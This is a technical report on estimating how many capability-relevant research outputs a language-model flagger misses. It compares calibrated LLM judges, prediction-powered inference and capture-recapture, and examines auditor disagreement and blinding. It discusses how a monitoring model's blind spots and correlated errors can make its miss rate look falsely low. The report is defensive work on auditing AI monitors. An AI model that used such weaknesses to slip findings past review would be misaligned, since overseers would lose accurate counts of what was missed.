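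In the running example, a false-positive rate of just 0.2% would make half of the second model's marks wrong. An organisation that uses the model's count as an estimate should therefore make the model very strict. If auditors will instead read the marked outputs to find misses, the model should be fairly lenient, since a false alarm only gives them one more output to read.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

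In 1978 the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published a way to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the audit, let *m* be the share of unflagged outputs that the second model marks and *e* the elusion rate. Then *m* = *se* + *f*(1 − *e*), and solving for *e* gives

*e* = (*m* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*).

With *m* = 1.206%, *f* = 1% and *s* = 80%, this gives an elusion rate of 0.26%, or 25 missed findings, which is exactly right. The difficulty is that nobody knows *s* and *f*. Auditors have to estimate them by labelling outputs that the model has also judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the result:

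[*m*(1 − *m*)/*N* + (1 − *e*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀ + *e*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁] ÷ (*s* − *f*)².

Here *N* is the number of outputs the model judged, *n*₀ is the number of clean outputs that auditors labelled, and *n*₁ is the number of real findings they labelled. The first term drops out if the model has read every unflagged output and the organisation only cares about those outputs. The other two terms depend on human labels, so having the model read more outputs does not reduce them.

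Suppose somebody tells the organisation that *s* is 80%, so that auditors need to estimate only *f*, and they label 300 clean outputs. On average the model will have wrongly marked 3 of them, but the number varies by chance:

| False alarms among 300 clean outputs | Estimated false-positive rate | Estimated missed findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 105 |
| 2 | 0.67% | 65 |
| 3 | 1.00% | 25 |
| 4 | 1.33% | below zero |

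In about 35% of audits, auditors would find four or more false alarms, and the estimated number of missed findings would be negative. The typical error is about 70, which is worse than ignoring the second model and counting the finds in a random sample of 300. Auditors would have to label about 5,800 clean outputs to bring the error down to 10, whereas they could do the same by reading a simple random sample of 1,900 outputs. Dobi and colleagues also note that estimating a small false-positive rate takes many confirmed negatives. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, the false-positive rate is 83% of the measured rate.

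Sensitivity is even harder to estimate because doing so requires real missed findings, and a random sample contains one in every 384 outputs. Suppose auditors have five, and the second model marked four. The estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval from 28% to 99%. Even if *f* were known exactly, the corrected number of missed findings could range from 20 to 72.

### Prediction-powered inference

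Angelopoulos and four colleagues introduced another approach in the journal *Science* in 2023, which they called *prediction-powered inference*. It uses the model's labels for every item, then subtracts the model's average error as measured by people on a random sample. For the audit, the estimated number of missed findings is

(outputs the model marked) − (*U* ÷ *n*) × (false alarms in the sample − findings the model overlooked in the sample).

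With *U* = 9,600 and *n* = 300, each error by the second model in the sample represents 32 errors across all the unflagged outputs. If auditors find three false alarms and no overlooked findings, the estimate is the model's count of 116 minus 96, or 20 missed findings. With two false alarms the estimate would be 52, and with four it would be −12.

Auditors don't need to know *s* or *f* to use this method. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimate is correct on average for any sample size, however poor the model, and that in large samples it varies less than the Rogan-Gladen estimate. The paper's variance formula also implies that, when findings are rare, the method is more precise than a plain human sample only if the model makes fewer errors than there are findings to count. Here the second model makes 101 errors (96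 false alarms and 5 oversights) and there are 25 missed findings, so the variance is about four times that of a plain human sample, and the estimate's typical error is 56 findings. If the false-positive rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, the model would make only about 15 errors, and the estimate's typical error would be 21 findings.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) adds a weight that determines how much the estimate relies on the model. A weight of 0 uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. In the example, the best weight is about 0.17, which reduces the typical error from 28 to 26. This improvement is worthwhile, but auditors could get the same one by reading about 350 outputs instead of 300.

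In practice, auditors also have to estimate the weight from the audit sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines the claim that this method never does worse than human labels alone, and points out that the method relies heavily on the small human sample even with unlimited model labels. In the running example, 45% of samples of 300 contain no missed finding. The estimated weight is then zero, and the estimated number of missed findings is also zero, as it would be without a second model. The usual formula would give an interval of zero width. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports a related problem with a method that uses a model to guide which items people label. On one dataset of rare events, the method's intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have.

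The second model therefore helps most when it decides what auditors read:

| Use of 300 human reads | Typical error, in missed findings |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction, with sensitivity already known | 70 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 56 |
| Simple random sample, no second model | 28 |
| PPI++, with the best weight already known | 26 |
| All 116 marked outputs and 184 of the rest | 16 |

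### When direct human reading needs fewer labels

Tests on real data suggest that model judges often save no human labels, even when the thing being counted is common. Lee and colleagues compared using human labels to calibrate a model judge with using the same number of labels to estimate the rate directly. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, direct human labelling was more precise than any of the seven calibrated judges they tried. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough for the calibrated judge to be more precise than direct labelling.

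The judge has its best chance when the true rate is near one half. At an elusion rate of 0.26%, a second model with equal sensitivity and specificity would pass the same test only if both were above 99.7%. A model with 80% sensitivity would pass only if it raised fewer than about one false alarm per 800 clean outputs.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had each of eight models judge the answers of the other seven, which gave 56 pairs on each of two question sets. For each pair, they calculated the ratio of human labels needed for a direct audit to those needed to calibrate the judge, so a ratio above 1 means that using the judge saves labels. The ratio exceeded 1 for only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The highest was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet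 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but its ratio was 0.25, so calibrating it would take four times as many human labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 got 81% of those questions right, so a judge that approved every answer would be correct 81% of the time.

Their formula gives a ratio of 0.16 for the second model in the running example, which means using it takes about six times as many human labels as reading outputs directly. The true number is higher, because the formula leaves out the work of finding real positives to calibrate on. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this extra work, which is modest when half of all answers are correct but very large when only one output in 384 contains a missed finding.

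### Error rates measured somewhere else

When positives are scarce, auditors can measure the second model's sensitivity on findings from another source. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction allows the calibration set to contain a far larger share of positives than the live data, so long as the second model is equally likely to recognise a positive in both. Prediction-powered inference doesn't allow this, because it assumes that the model's average error is the same in the calibration set and the live data.

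Estimating *s*, the share of real findings that the second model recognises, from the 100 confirmed findings among the flagged outputs will probably give too high a figure, because the findings the flagger caught are probably easier to recognise than the ones it missed. Suppose the second model recognises 95 of those 100 but only 10 of the 25 that the flagger missed, and marks 106 unflagged outputs in total, including those 10. With *s* set to 95%, the correction gives about 10 missed findings when the true number is 25.

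Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how much a judge's error rates can vary. He summarises a judge by *J*, its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, which is also the divisor in the Rogan-Gladen formula. With Mistral Large as the judge, *J* was 0.38 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.09 on another's. At 0.09, the correction multiplies any error in the measured rates by about eleven. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better. In simulations with a weak judge whose quality differed widely between the two models, the corrected comparison was worse than the raw one.

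*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead assumes limits on the judge's error rates and builds them into the estimate from the start. This could help where the limits are well known, but for the second model they would have to be very narrow. If *f* could lie anywhere between 0.5% and 1.2%, the estimate would range from 85 missed findings down to 1.

### The 500 excluded preprints

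*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) came close to auditing what its keyword filter had missed, but it used models for work that needed human reviewers. The study examined how much dual-use research, meaning work that could also be used to cause harm, appears on the preprint server bioRxiv. It covered the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025. The filter, built from terms such as the names of dangerous pathogens and toxins in official control lists, kept 2,361 of these and excluded the other 50,352.

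GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent papers that the filter had kept. It rated each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work made a pathogen more lethal or extended the range of species it could infect. It did this three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on any criterion counted as flagged.

As a check, the researchers drew 500 papers at random from the excluded ones, which is how an audit for misses would begin. But they had models score these papers too, and no experts read them. They also described the 500 as a negative control. Because the papers contained none of the keywords, the researchers expected nothing in them to deserve a flag, an expectation that an audit would have tested. They therefore took low scores as a sign that the scoring worked.

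The paper reports that the 500 had a mean score of 0.020 across the 17 criteria, but not how many reached 3 on any of them. That mean amounts to 170 points in total. A paper needs only 3 points on one criterion to be flagged, so as many as 56 of the 500 could have qualified, which is 11% of the sample, or about 5,600 of the excluded papers. The real number is probably much lower, since relevant papers tend to score on several criteria. A bird flu paper used as an example in the study's instructions scored 20 points on the criteria for dangerous research and pandemic pathogens, and 170 points would cover only eight papers like that. Eight in 500 would still mean about 800 missed papers.

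If experts had read all 500 and found nothing relevant, up to 3/500 of the excluded papers, or about 300, could still be relevant by the rule of three. If the 1,000 papers that GPT-4.1 scored are typical of the 2,361 kept, the whole kept set would yield about 550 flagged papers, and the keyword filter could have missed about 35% of all the relevant ones. If models did the reading and recognised only 80% of relevant papers, the limit would rise to about 375. Nobody has measured what share these models recognise.

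The models also disagreed about how high to score. On the papers that the filter had kept, GPT-4.1 gave a mean score of 1.162, while gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, gave 0.19. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's charts, in which most of GPT-4.1's scores are zero. When scoring was repeated, each model was fairly consistent on some criteria and inconsistent on others, but even consistent scores can be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake three times in a row. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the work lacks large-scale human validation and plan to compare the scores with experts' labels.

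### Capture-recapture with two flaggers

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If half of the second catch carries a mark, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. With two flaggers in place of two fishing trips, the estimated total is

(findings A caught × findings B caught) ÷ findings both caught.

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies this method to a sample of 2,000 prediction markets. A keyword search picked out 49, a search by meaning picked out 56, and 30 were on both lists. After a small adjustment for bias, the estimated total is 91, with a 95% interval of 78 to 104. The two searches found 75 different markets, so about 16 were on neither list.

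Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024) test a more elaborate version for document review in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*. They use several classifiers to suggest documents, estimate how many relevant ones remain, and stop reading when few seem to be left. The method performed well in simulations on several datasets.

Such an estimate is appealing because it needs no random sample of unflagged outputs. In the running example, the second model would read all 10,000 outputs and people would confirm its marks. Suppose it catches 80% of the findings, whether or not the flagger caught them. It then catches 80 of the flagger's 100 findings and 20 of the 25 the flagger missed, for a total of 100. The estimated number of findings is 100 × 100 ÷ 80, or 125, which is the true number.

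The formula assumes, however, that the second model does equally well on the findings the flagger caught and the ones it missed. Two language models with similar training are likely to find the same things hard. If *C* is the number of findings the flagger caught, the estimated number of missed findings is *C* × (new finds) ÷ (finds in common). This equals, on average, the true number multiplied by

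(the second model's sensitivity on the flagger's misses) ÷ (its sensitivity on the flagger's catches).

| Caught, of the flagger's 100 | Caught, of the 25 misses | Estimated missed findings |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 25 |
| 90 | 15 | 17 |
| 95 | 10 | 11 |
| 98 | 2 | 2 |

The more the two models miss the same findings, the lower the estimate of missed findings. In the last row, the models agree on nearly everything, and the organisation would conclude that the flagger had missed two findings when it had missed 25. The confidence interval does not reflect this error. In the row with 95 and 10, the standard 95% interval is about 9 to 12 missed findings.

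This kind of dependence often causes underestimates in public health and demography, according to *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017). *What Prediction Markets Can See* treats its figure as a diagnostic rather than a total, because dependence between its two searches would make the figure too low. An organisation could do the same, taking a high estimate as a good reason to worry about the flagger without taking a low one as a good reason to trust it.

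In *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020) replace the assumption of independence with limits on how dependent the lists could be, and calculate a range for the number of people who inject drugs in Brussels. In the running example, the organisation might assume that the second model is at least half as good at catching the findings the flagger missed as the ones it caught. Since the second model caught 95 of the flagger's catches and 10 of its misses, the range would be 11 to 21 missed findings. This is still too low, because the model was only 42% as good on the misses. People would have to read outputs that neither model marked to find out whether such a limit is reasonable.

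## Handling auditors who disagree or make mistakes

Every estimate so far relies on auditors' labels of which outputs contain a capability-relevant finding, and most of the calculations treat those labels as correct. But auditors will sometimes overlook a finding or mark an output that contains none, and they will also disagree about outputs they all understand. Findings are so rare among the unflagged outputs that a few wrong labels can change the result more than the flagger's real misses do.

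### How far experts disagree

Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers of dual-use research to assess four projects from iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology. One project engineered a fungus to get past the immune defences of cockroaches. Between 8 and 11 reviewers assessed each project. They read a background packet, answered questions based on US government guidance, and rated the risk of misuse from 1 to 5.

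On two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five levels. Their estimates of the share of current synthetic biology research that could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%. Two randomly chosen experts agreed on only about 60% of the precautions a project might need, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Greene and colleagues also surveyed 49 students and found no evidence that the experts' risk ratings varied less than the students'.

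These figures probably overstate the disagreement in ordinary reviews. Greene and colleagues chose projects that were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous, and the experts worked alone and couldn't ask the project teams questions. Most unflagged research outputs will be much easier to judge. But the estimate depends on the few that might count as misses, and those are likely to be borderline too.

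A detailed checklist doesn't necessarily help auditors agree. *Discrepancy review* (2022) compared manuscripts with the plans their authors had registered in advance. Reviewers checked 18 features of each study and rated each mismatch as negligible, minor or major. Agreement on those ratings was low, partly because reviewers used the labels differently. When neither document mentioned a feature, for example, some called the problem negligible and others minor. Auditors could probably settle such differences beforehand by labelling the same 20 outputs, comparing answers and adding a rule to the codebook. The checklist also took a median of 105 minutes for clinical trials, compared with 28 for a shorter set of guiding questions.

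### Why 85% agreement can mean very little

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge individual criticisms from peer reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, without a training session. For each of 568 criticisms by human reviewers, two scientists independently judged whether it was correct, and they agreed 84.7% of the time. Two standard measures of agreement differed widely on these judgments. Cohen's kappa was 0.12, which researchers conventionally call "slight" agreement, and Gwet's AC1 was 0.81, or "almost perfect".

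Both measures try to remove the agreement that would happen by chance. If *A* is the share of items on which two people agree and *E* is the share on which they would agree by chance, both are equal to

(*A* − *E*) ÷ (1 − *E*).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The measures differ in how they define *E*. Cohen's kappa calculates *E* as if each person labeled items at random, but at their own usual rate. If one person marks a share *r*₁ of the items and the other marks *r*₂, then *E* = *r*₁*r*₂ + (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂). Gwet's AC1 uses *E* = 2*r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the average of the two rates.

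In each of the three cases in this table, two auditors read the same 300 outputs and disagree about 12, with each marking 6 that the other passes.

| Both mark | Only one marks | Neither marks | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 12 | 144 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 12 | 286 | 96% | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 12 | 288 | 96% | −0.02 | 0.96 |

In the middle row, each auditor marks 8 outputs, or 2.7%. Two people who each marked 2.7% of outputs at random would agree 94.8% of the time, because they would both pass nearly everything. The auditors' 96% agreement is only slightly higher, so kappa is low. AC1's estimate of chance agreement is only 5.2%, so AC1 stays close to the raw agreement of 96%. In the last row, AC1 is still 0.96 even though the auditors don't agree on any findings.

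Statisticians call the fall in kappa a paradox because the raw agreement hasn't changed. Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 for this reason, which is reasonable if the aim is to show that most labels are stable. For an audit, kappa's low score is the better warning, because the estimate depends on the outputs auditors mark and hardly at all on the thousands everybody passes.

Their own data show the difference. If both scientists rejected criticisms at about the same rate, the published figures imply that both rejected about 11 of the 568 human criticisms and exactly one of them rejected another 87. So when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed about a fifth of the time. For criticisms written by AI reviewers, the same calculation gives more than half the time. AC1 is nearly the same for human and AI criticisms, at 0.81 and 0.84, whereas kappa is 0.12 for human criticisms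 and 0.47 for AI ones.

An audit report should therefore give the number of outputs that both auditors marked and the number that only one marked. The organisation will have to get these counts mainly from flagged outputs, because a sample of 300 unflagged ones contains too few findings.

Agreement also tends to fall when the scale has more levels. The scientists in the *Nature* study agreed only 60% of the time on whether a correct criticism was significant, marginally significant or not significant. Auditors who score findings from 0 to 3 will probably disagree at a similar rate, which is another reason to be cautious about separate estimates for major findings.

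### When auditors mark outputs that contain nothing

If a flagger misses nothing, but auditors wrongly report a finding in 1% of the outputs that have none, their mistakes scale up to 96 apparent missed findings among the 9,600 unflagged outputs. With 100 confirmed findings among the flagged outputs, the false-negative rate then appears to be 96 ÷ 196, or 49%, instead of zero.

| Clean outputs wrongly marked | Apparent false-negative rate, perfect flagger | Apparent false-negative rate, 25 real misses |
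|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 32% | 42% |
| 1% | 49% | 55% |

At an error rate of 1%, the audit can hardly distinguish a perfect flagger from one that misses a fifth of all findings. Reading more outputs doesn't help, because the number of wrong marks grows in proportion. Auditor errors have much less effect on the count of findings among the flagged outputs. Only 300 of those outputs contain no finding, so the same error rate would add three false confirmations to the 100 correct ones.

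If auditors wrongly mark 1% of a sample of 300 unflagged outputs, they make three wrong marks. The organisation could try to subtract these with the Rogan-Gladen correction, but the auditors' error rate is so small that it is as hard to estimate as the second model's was. Three marks are few enough for somebody to check each one.

Wrong marks distort the estimate more when the organisation has sampled some groups more heavily than others. In the earlier split by flagger score, auditors read only 100 of the 9,000 low-scoring outputs. With an error rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that they wrongly mark at least one of those 100 as a finding, and each such mark adds 90 to the estimated number of missed findings. The organisation should therefore recheck marks in the low-scoring group most carefully.

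### When auditors overlook findings

Finding nothing in a sample is weaker evidence when the auditor recognises only some findings. If a share *p* of the unflagged outputs contain a finding, an auditor with sensitivity *s* will mark only a share *sp*. By the rule of three, the auditor must read about 3 ÷ (*sp*) outputs without marking any to rule out a rate of *p* with 95% confidence. An auditor with 80% sensitivity has to read 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, times as many outputs as a perfect one.

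Mohl and colleagues used this reasoning to decide how many agent transcripts to read when checking a benchmark for flaws. If they found no instance of a given flaw, they wanted to be able to conclude that fewer than 5% of the transcripts contained it. A perfect grader would have to read 59 transcripts. They planned for about 75 with human graders, assuming a sensitivity of 80%, and about 120 with scanners, assuming 50%.

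| Reader's sensitivity | Clean reads needed to rule out a 5% rate | Missed findings still possible after 300 clean reads in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 94 |
| 80% | 74 | 118 |
| 50% | 119 | 190 |

The 80% and 50% were planning assumptions. When Mohl and colleagues later compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's scans with human grades, its weighted sensitivity was below 50% for all four kinds of flaw. For tool failures it was 17%, and at that sensitivity a clean result would require about 350 transcripts instead of 120. Nobody measured the human graders' sensitivity. Mohl and colleagues warn that the graders may also have missed flaws, because long transcripts full of code are hard to read.

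The calculation also assumes that nobody wrongly reports a flaw, since more graders would check every suspected one. Without those checks, graders who wrongly marked 5% of clean transcripts as flawed could not show that the flaw rate was below 5%, however many transcripts they read.

Auditors who overlook findings in the unflagged sample distort the estimated false-negative rate less than the estimated count of missed findings, because they probably overlook some in the flagged pile too. If experts recognise 80% of the findings in both, the 100 they confirmed in the flagged pile represent 125 real ones. The upper bound on the false-negative rate after 300 clean reads is then 118 ÷ (125 + 118), or 49%, almost the same as the 48% for perfect auditors.

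This cancellation works only if auditors recognise the same share of findings among flagged and unflagged outputs, and they probably don't. The findings a language model overlooks may be ones that the write-up mentions only in passing, which people are also more likely to overlook. If auditors recognise 90% of findings among the flagged outputs but 60% among the unflagged ones, the bound rises to 59%.

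### Checking the marks

Having a second auditor read every marked output takes little extra work. How the two auditors' disagreements are handled matters more. The next table assumes that every auditor has a sensitivity of 80%, wrongly marks 1% of clean outputs, and makes mistakes independently of the others. The sample is again 300 unflagged outputs.

| Procedure | Extra reads | Sensitivity | Missed findings that the audit wrongly adds |
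|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor reads each output | 0 | 80% | 96 |
| A second auditor can veto any mark | about 4 | 64% | 1 |
| A second auditor reads each marked output, and a third settles any split | about 7 | 77% | 2 |
| Two auditors read everything, and a third settles any split | about 306 | 90% | 3 |

A veto removes nearly all the wrong marks but also a fifth of the correct ones. Adding a third auditor avoids most of that loss and requires about three more reads. At half an hour per output, the extra reading takes three or four hours in total, compared with 150 hours for the original sample, so it is well worth doing.

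Having two auditors read everything takes much more time, which is usually better spent on new outputs. Suppose the organisation has time for another 300 reads and the auditors find nothing. If it uses them for second readings of the same sample, up to about 105 missed findings could remain. If it uses them for 300 new outputs and checks only the marks, up to about 60 could remain. Second readings are more useful if the organisation has no idea how good its auditors are, but there are less time-consuming ways to find out.

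Auditors' mistakes won't be fully independent, because an output that confuses one auditor may well confuse the next, particularly if both trained in the same field. If a second and third auditor accepted half of the wrong marks, 48 of the 96 false missed findings would remain. The third auditor should therefore be somebody who knows the technique well.

Rechecking only the items an auditor marked as findings cannot recover the findings that the auditor missed. The Legal Track of TREC, a long-running series of search-system evaluations, had this problem. Reviewers labelled several thousand documents, and the competing teams could then appeal a label to a senior lawyer, whose decision was final. But no team had a reason to appeal a "not relevant" label on a document that none of them had retrieved. Some relevant documents therefore probably stayed mislabelled, which would have made every team's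 recall look better than it was. The appeals also took so long that, over three years, the final labels were never ready in time for the annual conference.

*Assessor error in stratified evaluation* (Webber, Oard and colleagues, 2010) proposes that an authority check a sample of the labels, so that evaluators can estimate the error rates without waiting for appeals. This would work well for outputs that auditors wrongly marked as findings, but badly for findings they overlooked, because unflagged outputs contain so few findings. If a senior expert reread 100 of the outputs that auditors had passed, the expert would have about a one in twenty chance of finding one that they should have marked.

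### Measuring the auditors themselves

Measuring auditors' sensitivity requires outputs that contain findings, and many flagged outputs do. About 25 of every 100 flagged outputs will contain a finding. If two auditors independently read 100 of them, each with a sensitivity of 80%, both will mark about 16 of the 25 findings, each will mark about 4 that the other missed, and both will miss about one. Of the 20 findings that the second auditor marked, the first also marked 16, so the first auditor's sensitivity is about 80%. This is the capture-recapture calculation again, so it will overestimate both auditors' sensitivity if some findings are hard for everybody to spot.

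An organisation can also slip known findings into the audit sample. Suppose it adds 20 from an earlier batch and the auditors mark 16. Their estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 94%. That is imprecise, but the test would expose an auditor who had stopped paying attention. Findings that earlier flaggers missed are better for this, if there are any, because those that a flagger caught are likely to be easier to spot.

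In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a more elaborate method for cases where nobody knows the right answers. Their model treats the true label of each item as unknown and gives each reader their own error rates. A computer starts with the majority vote on each item and uses those answers to estimate every reader's error rates. It then uses the error rates to estimate how likely each item is to be a real positive, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Such models are called *latent-class models* because the true class of each item is hidden.

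The calculation can be revealing even with error rates that somebody has simply assumed. Take an unflagged output, an elusion rate of 0.26%, and auditors who recognise 80% of findings and wrongly mark 1% of clean outputs. If one auditor marks the output, the chance that it really contains a finding is

(0.0026 × 0.8) ÷ (0.0026 × 0.8 + 0.9974 × 0.01),

or about 17%. If a second auditor also marks it, the chance rises to 94%, and if the second auditor passes it, the chance falls to 4%. An audit that counts every single mark as a missed finding is therefore mostly counting mistakes.

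Estimating auditors' error rates from their labels takes much more data. Two auditors' labels give three independent counts: the outputs both marked, those only the first marked, and those only the second marked. But the model has five unknowns, which are the share of outputs that contain findings and each auditor's sensitivity and specificity. Three auditors give seven counts for seven unknowns, so fitting the model requires at least three people to read the same outputs. Having three people read all 300 unflagged outputs would add 600 reads, and the sample would usually contain too few findings to estimate anyone's sensitivity. The organisation could fit the model to the flagged outputs instead, but would then have to assume that auditors are equally accurate on the unflagged ones.

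The standard latent-class model also assumes that auditors' mistakes are independent given the true label. If three auditors share a blind spot, they will agree, and the model will overestimate their reliability. For a single audit, planting known findings and checking every item the auditors mark seems a better use of time than fitting this model. The model could become worthwhile for an organisation that has the same auditors label many batches.

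### When nobody has made a mistake

All of these remedies assume that each output has one right answer. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, ask whether conflicting labels in legal cases come from a "difference of opinion or human error". Anyone running an audit has to ask the same question, because adding readers reduces error but doesn't remove a difference of opinion.

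Greene and colleagues discuss several reasons why reviewers disagree. Some differences come from knowledge. Experts rated the projects less risky and less beneficial than students did, perhaps because they had seen more promising ideas fail. Other differences come from definitions. One project made psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, in bacteria. Students gave it an average risk of 3.5 and experts 1.8, possibly because the two groups disagreed about whether illegal drugs count as a dual-use problem. A sentence in the instructions could have settled that. The remaining differences come from values, such as how much risk a person will accept.

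Auditors can find out why they disagree if each writes down what a developer could do with the output and why that would or wouldn't matter. Suppose one auditor marks a new training method as capability-relevant and another passes it. If the second auditor reads the first one's note and says "I missed the part about other kinds of training", the second auditor made an error. If they disagree about whether a small improvement over public methods counts, the codebook needs a clearer cut-off. If they accept the same facts and cut-off but still disagree about whether the method would help anyone, a third auditor can break the tie, but the answer will depend on which third auditor the organisation chose.

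Discussion can hide disagreement between auditors. Greene and colleagues recommend that reviewers think privately and each share their view in full before the discussion begins, so that confident or senior members don't dominate. They also show how easily a group can lack a dissenter. Two of the eight experts who assessed one project wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all experts held that view, a random panel of five would include none of them 24% of the time. A panel that starts out in agreement tends to become more certain as it talks. Auditors should therefore record their own labels before any discussion, and the organisation should keep those labels even if the group later reaches a consensus.

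If auditors still disagree, for example over whether small capability spillovers matter, the organisation can report a separate estimate for each standard. Averaging the two positions would give a number that neither side accepts. If a strict auditor confirms 70 findings among the flagged outputs and none in the sample of 300 unflagged outputs, while an inclusive auditor confirms 150 and 3, the organisation would calculate one estimate from each auditor's counts.

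| Standard for flagged outputs | Standard for the audit sample | Best guess of false-negative rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 0% | 57% |
| Inclusive | Inclusive | 39% | 62% |
| Strict | Inclusive | 58% | 78% |
| Inclusive | Strict | 0% | 39% |

The last two rows show what happens if one person reviews the flagged outputs and another reads the audit sample. They mix two auditors' standards, and the bottom row is especially dangerous because it makes the flagger look far better than either auditor believes it is. Each auditor therefore has to label outputs from both piles. Reading all 400 flagged outputs twice would take 200 more hours. The organisation can save most of that time by having both auditors read a random 100 of them, but it must then account for sampling error in the number of confirmed findings.

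Upper bounds of 57% and 62% would probably lead to the same decision. If they didn't, somebody would have to choose a standard openly, because the choice can't be made statistically. Greene and colleagues mention the precedent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which assumes a very low tolerance for risk that it expects nearly everyone to accept, and requires whatever safety measures are needed to meet it. An organisation could likewise base its release decisions on the standard that gives the highest bound.

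### Blinding the auditors

An auditor who knows whether the filter flagged an output may be biased towards the same answer. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* proposes to prevent this in legal cases by embedding blind assessments in the ordinary review.

In the transcript study, graders of the final test set could see the scanners' outputs, but graders of the development set, which the researchers used to improve the scanners, could not. Mohl and colleagues allowed this because people struggled to find some of the flaws without help. But a grader who reads a scanner's confident explanation of a flaw may accept it too easily, and one who reads that there is no evidence of a flaw may stop looking. Either tendency would make the scanners appear more sensitive than they are.

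The published scores fit this worry without proving it. The researchers measured agreement between graders and scanners with a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. For seven of the eight combinations of scanner and flaw, agreement was higher on the test set than on the development set, even though the researchers had adjusted the scanners' instructions to suit the development set, which would normally make agreement higher there. For GPT-5.4 on ambiguous answer formats, kappa was 0.19 on the development set and 0.74 on the test set. Seeing the scanners' outputs may explain part of this difference. But the test set also used some different benchmarks, and graders read a higher proportion of flagged transcripts, which can raise kappa by itself.

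Auditors can use a model's help without this problem by working in two steps. They first label the output unaided and lock in their answer. They then read the model's notes and can revise their label, and the organisation keeps both versions. The locked labels show how well the auditors do alone, and the changes show what they had overlooked. The second step is useful only if a model has written notes on unflagged outputs, as the second model in the previous section could.

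The organisation can also easily hide which pile an output came from by shuffling the 400 flagged outputs together with the 300 unflagged ones and removing the flagger's scores. This requires no extra reading, because experts have to read all the flagged outputs anyway. About one output in seven would then contain a finding, which gives auditors a reason to stay alert. They would also apply the same standard to both piles. The main drawback is delay, since an organisation that wants to check flagged outputs as soon as they appear can't wait for a full batch.

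Random order also protects against auditors whose standards drift. Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin found in *Relatively Relevant* that people who judge documents for search engine tests change their idea of relevance over time. An auditor who has just read ten dull outputs may count the eleventh as a finding when they otherwise wouldn't have. If auditors read all the high-scoring outputs in the first week and all the low-scoring ones in the second, a shift in their standards would look like a difference between the groups. Giving each auditor a few of their earliest outputs again at the end would show how far their standards had moved. This would add perhaps ten reads per auditor, and the organisation should use the first labels in the estimate.

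## What a fixed review budget can establish

An organisation usually knows how many hours its experts can spare before it knows what they could establish in that time. At half an hour per output, reading the 400 flagged outputs in the running example takes 200 hours. The table below covers the additional reading, assuming that auditors read a simple random sample of the 9,600 unflagged outputs and find nothing capability-relevant.

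| Unflagged outputs read | Hours | Missed findings still possible | Upper bound on false-negative rate | Chance of finding nothing if 25 are missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 556 | 85% | 88% |
| 100 | 50 | 281 | 74% | 77% |
| 300 | 150 | 94 | 48% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 27 | 21% | 6% |
| 2,120 | 1,060 | 11 | 10% | 0.2% |

If an expert reads 50 randomly chosen unflagged outputs, which takes about three working days, and finds nothing, the filter could still have missed more than five findings for every one it caught. Lowering the upper bound on missed findings to 10% takes one expert more than half a year.

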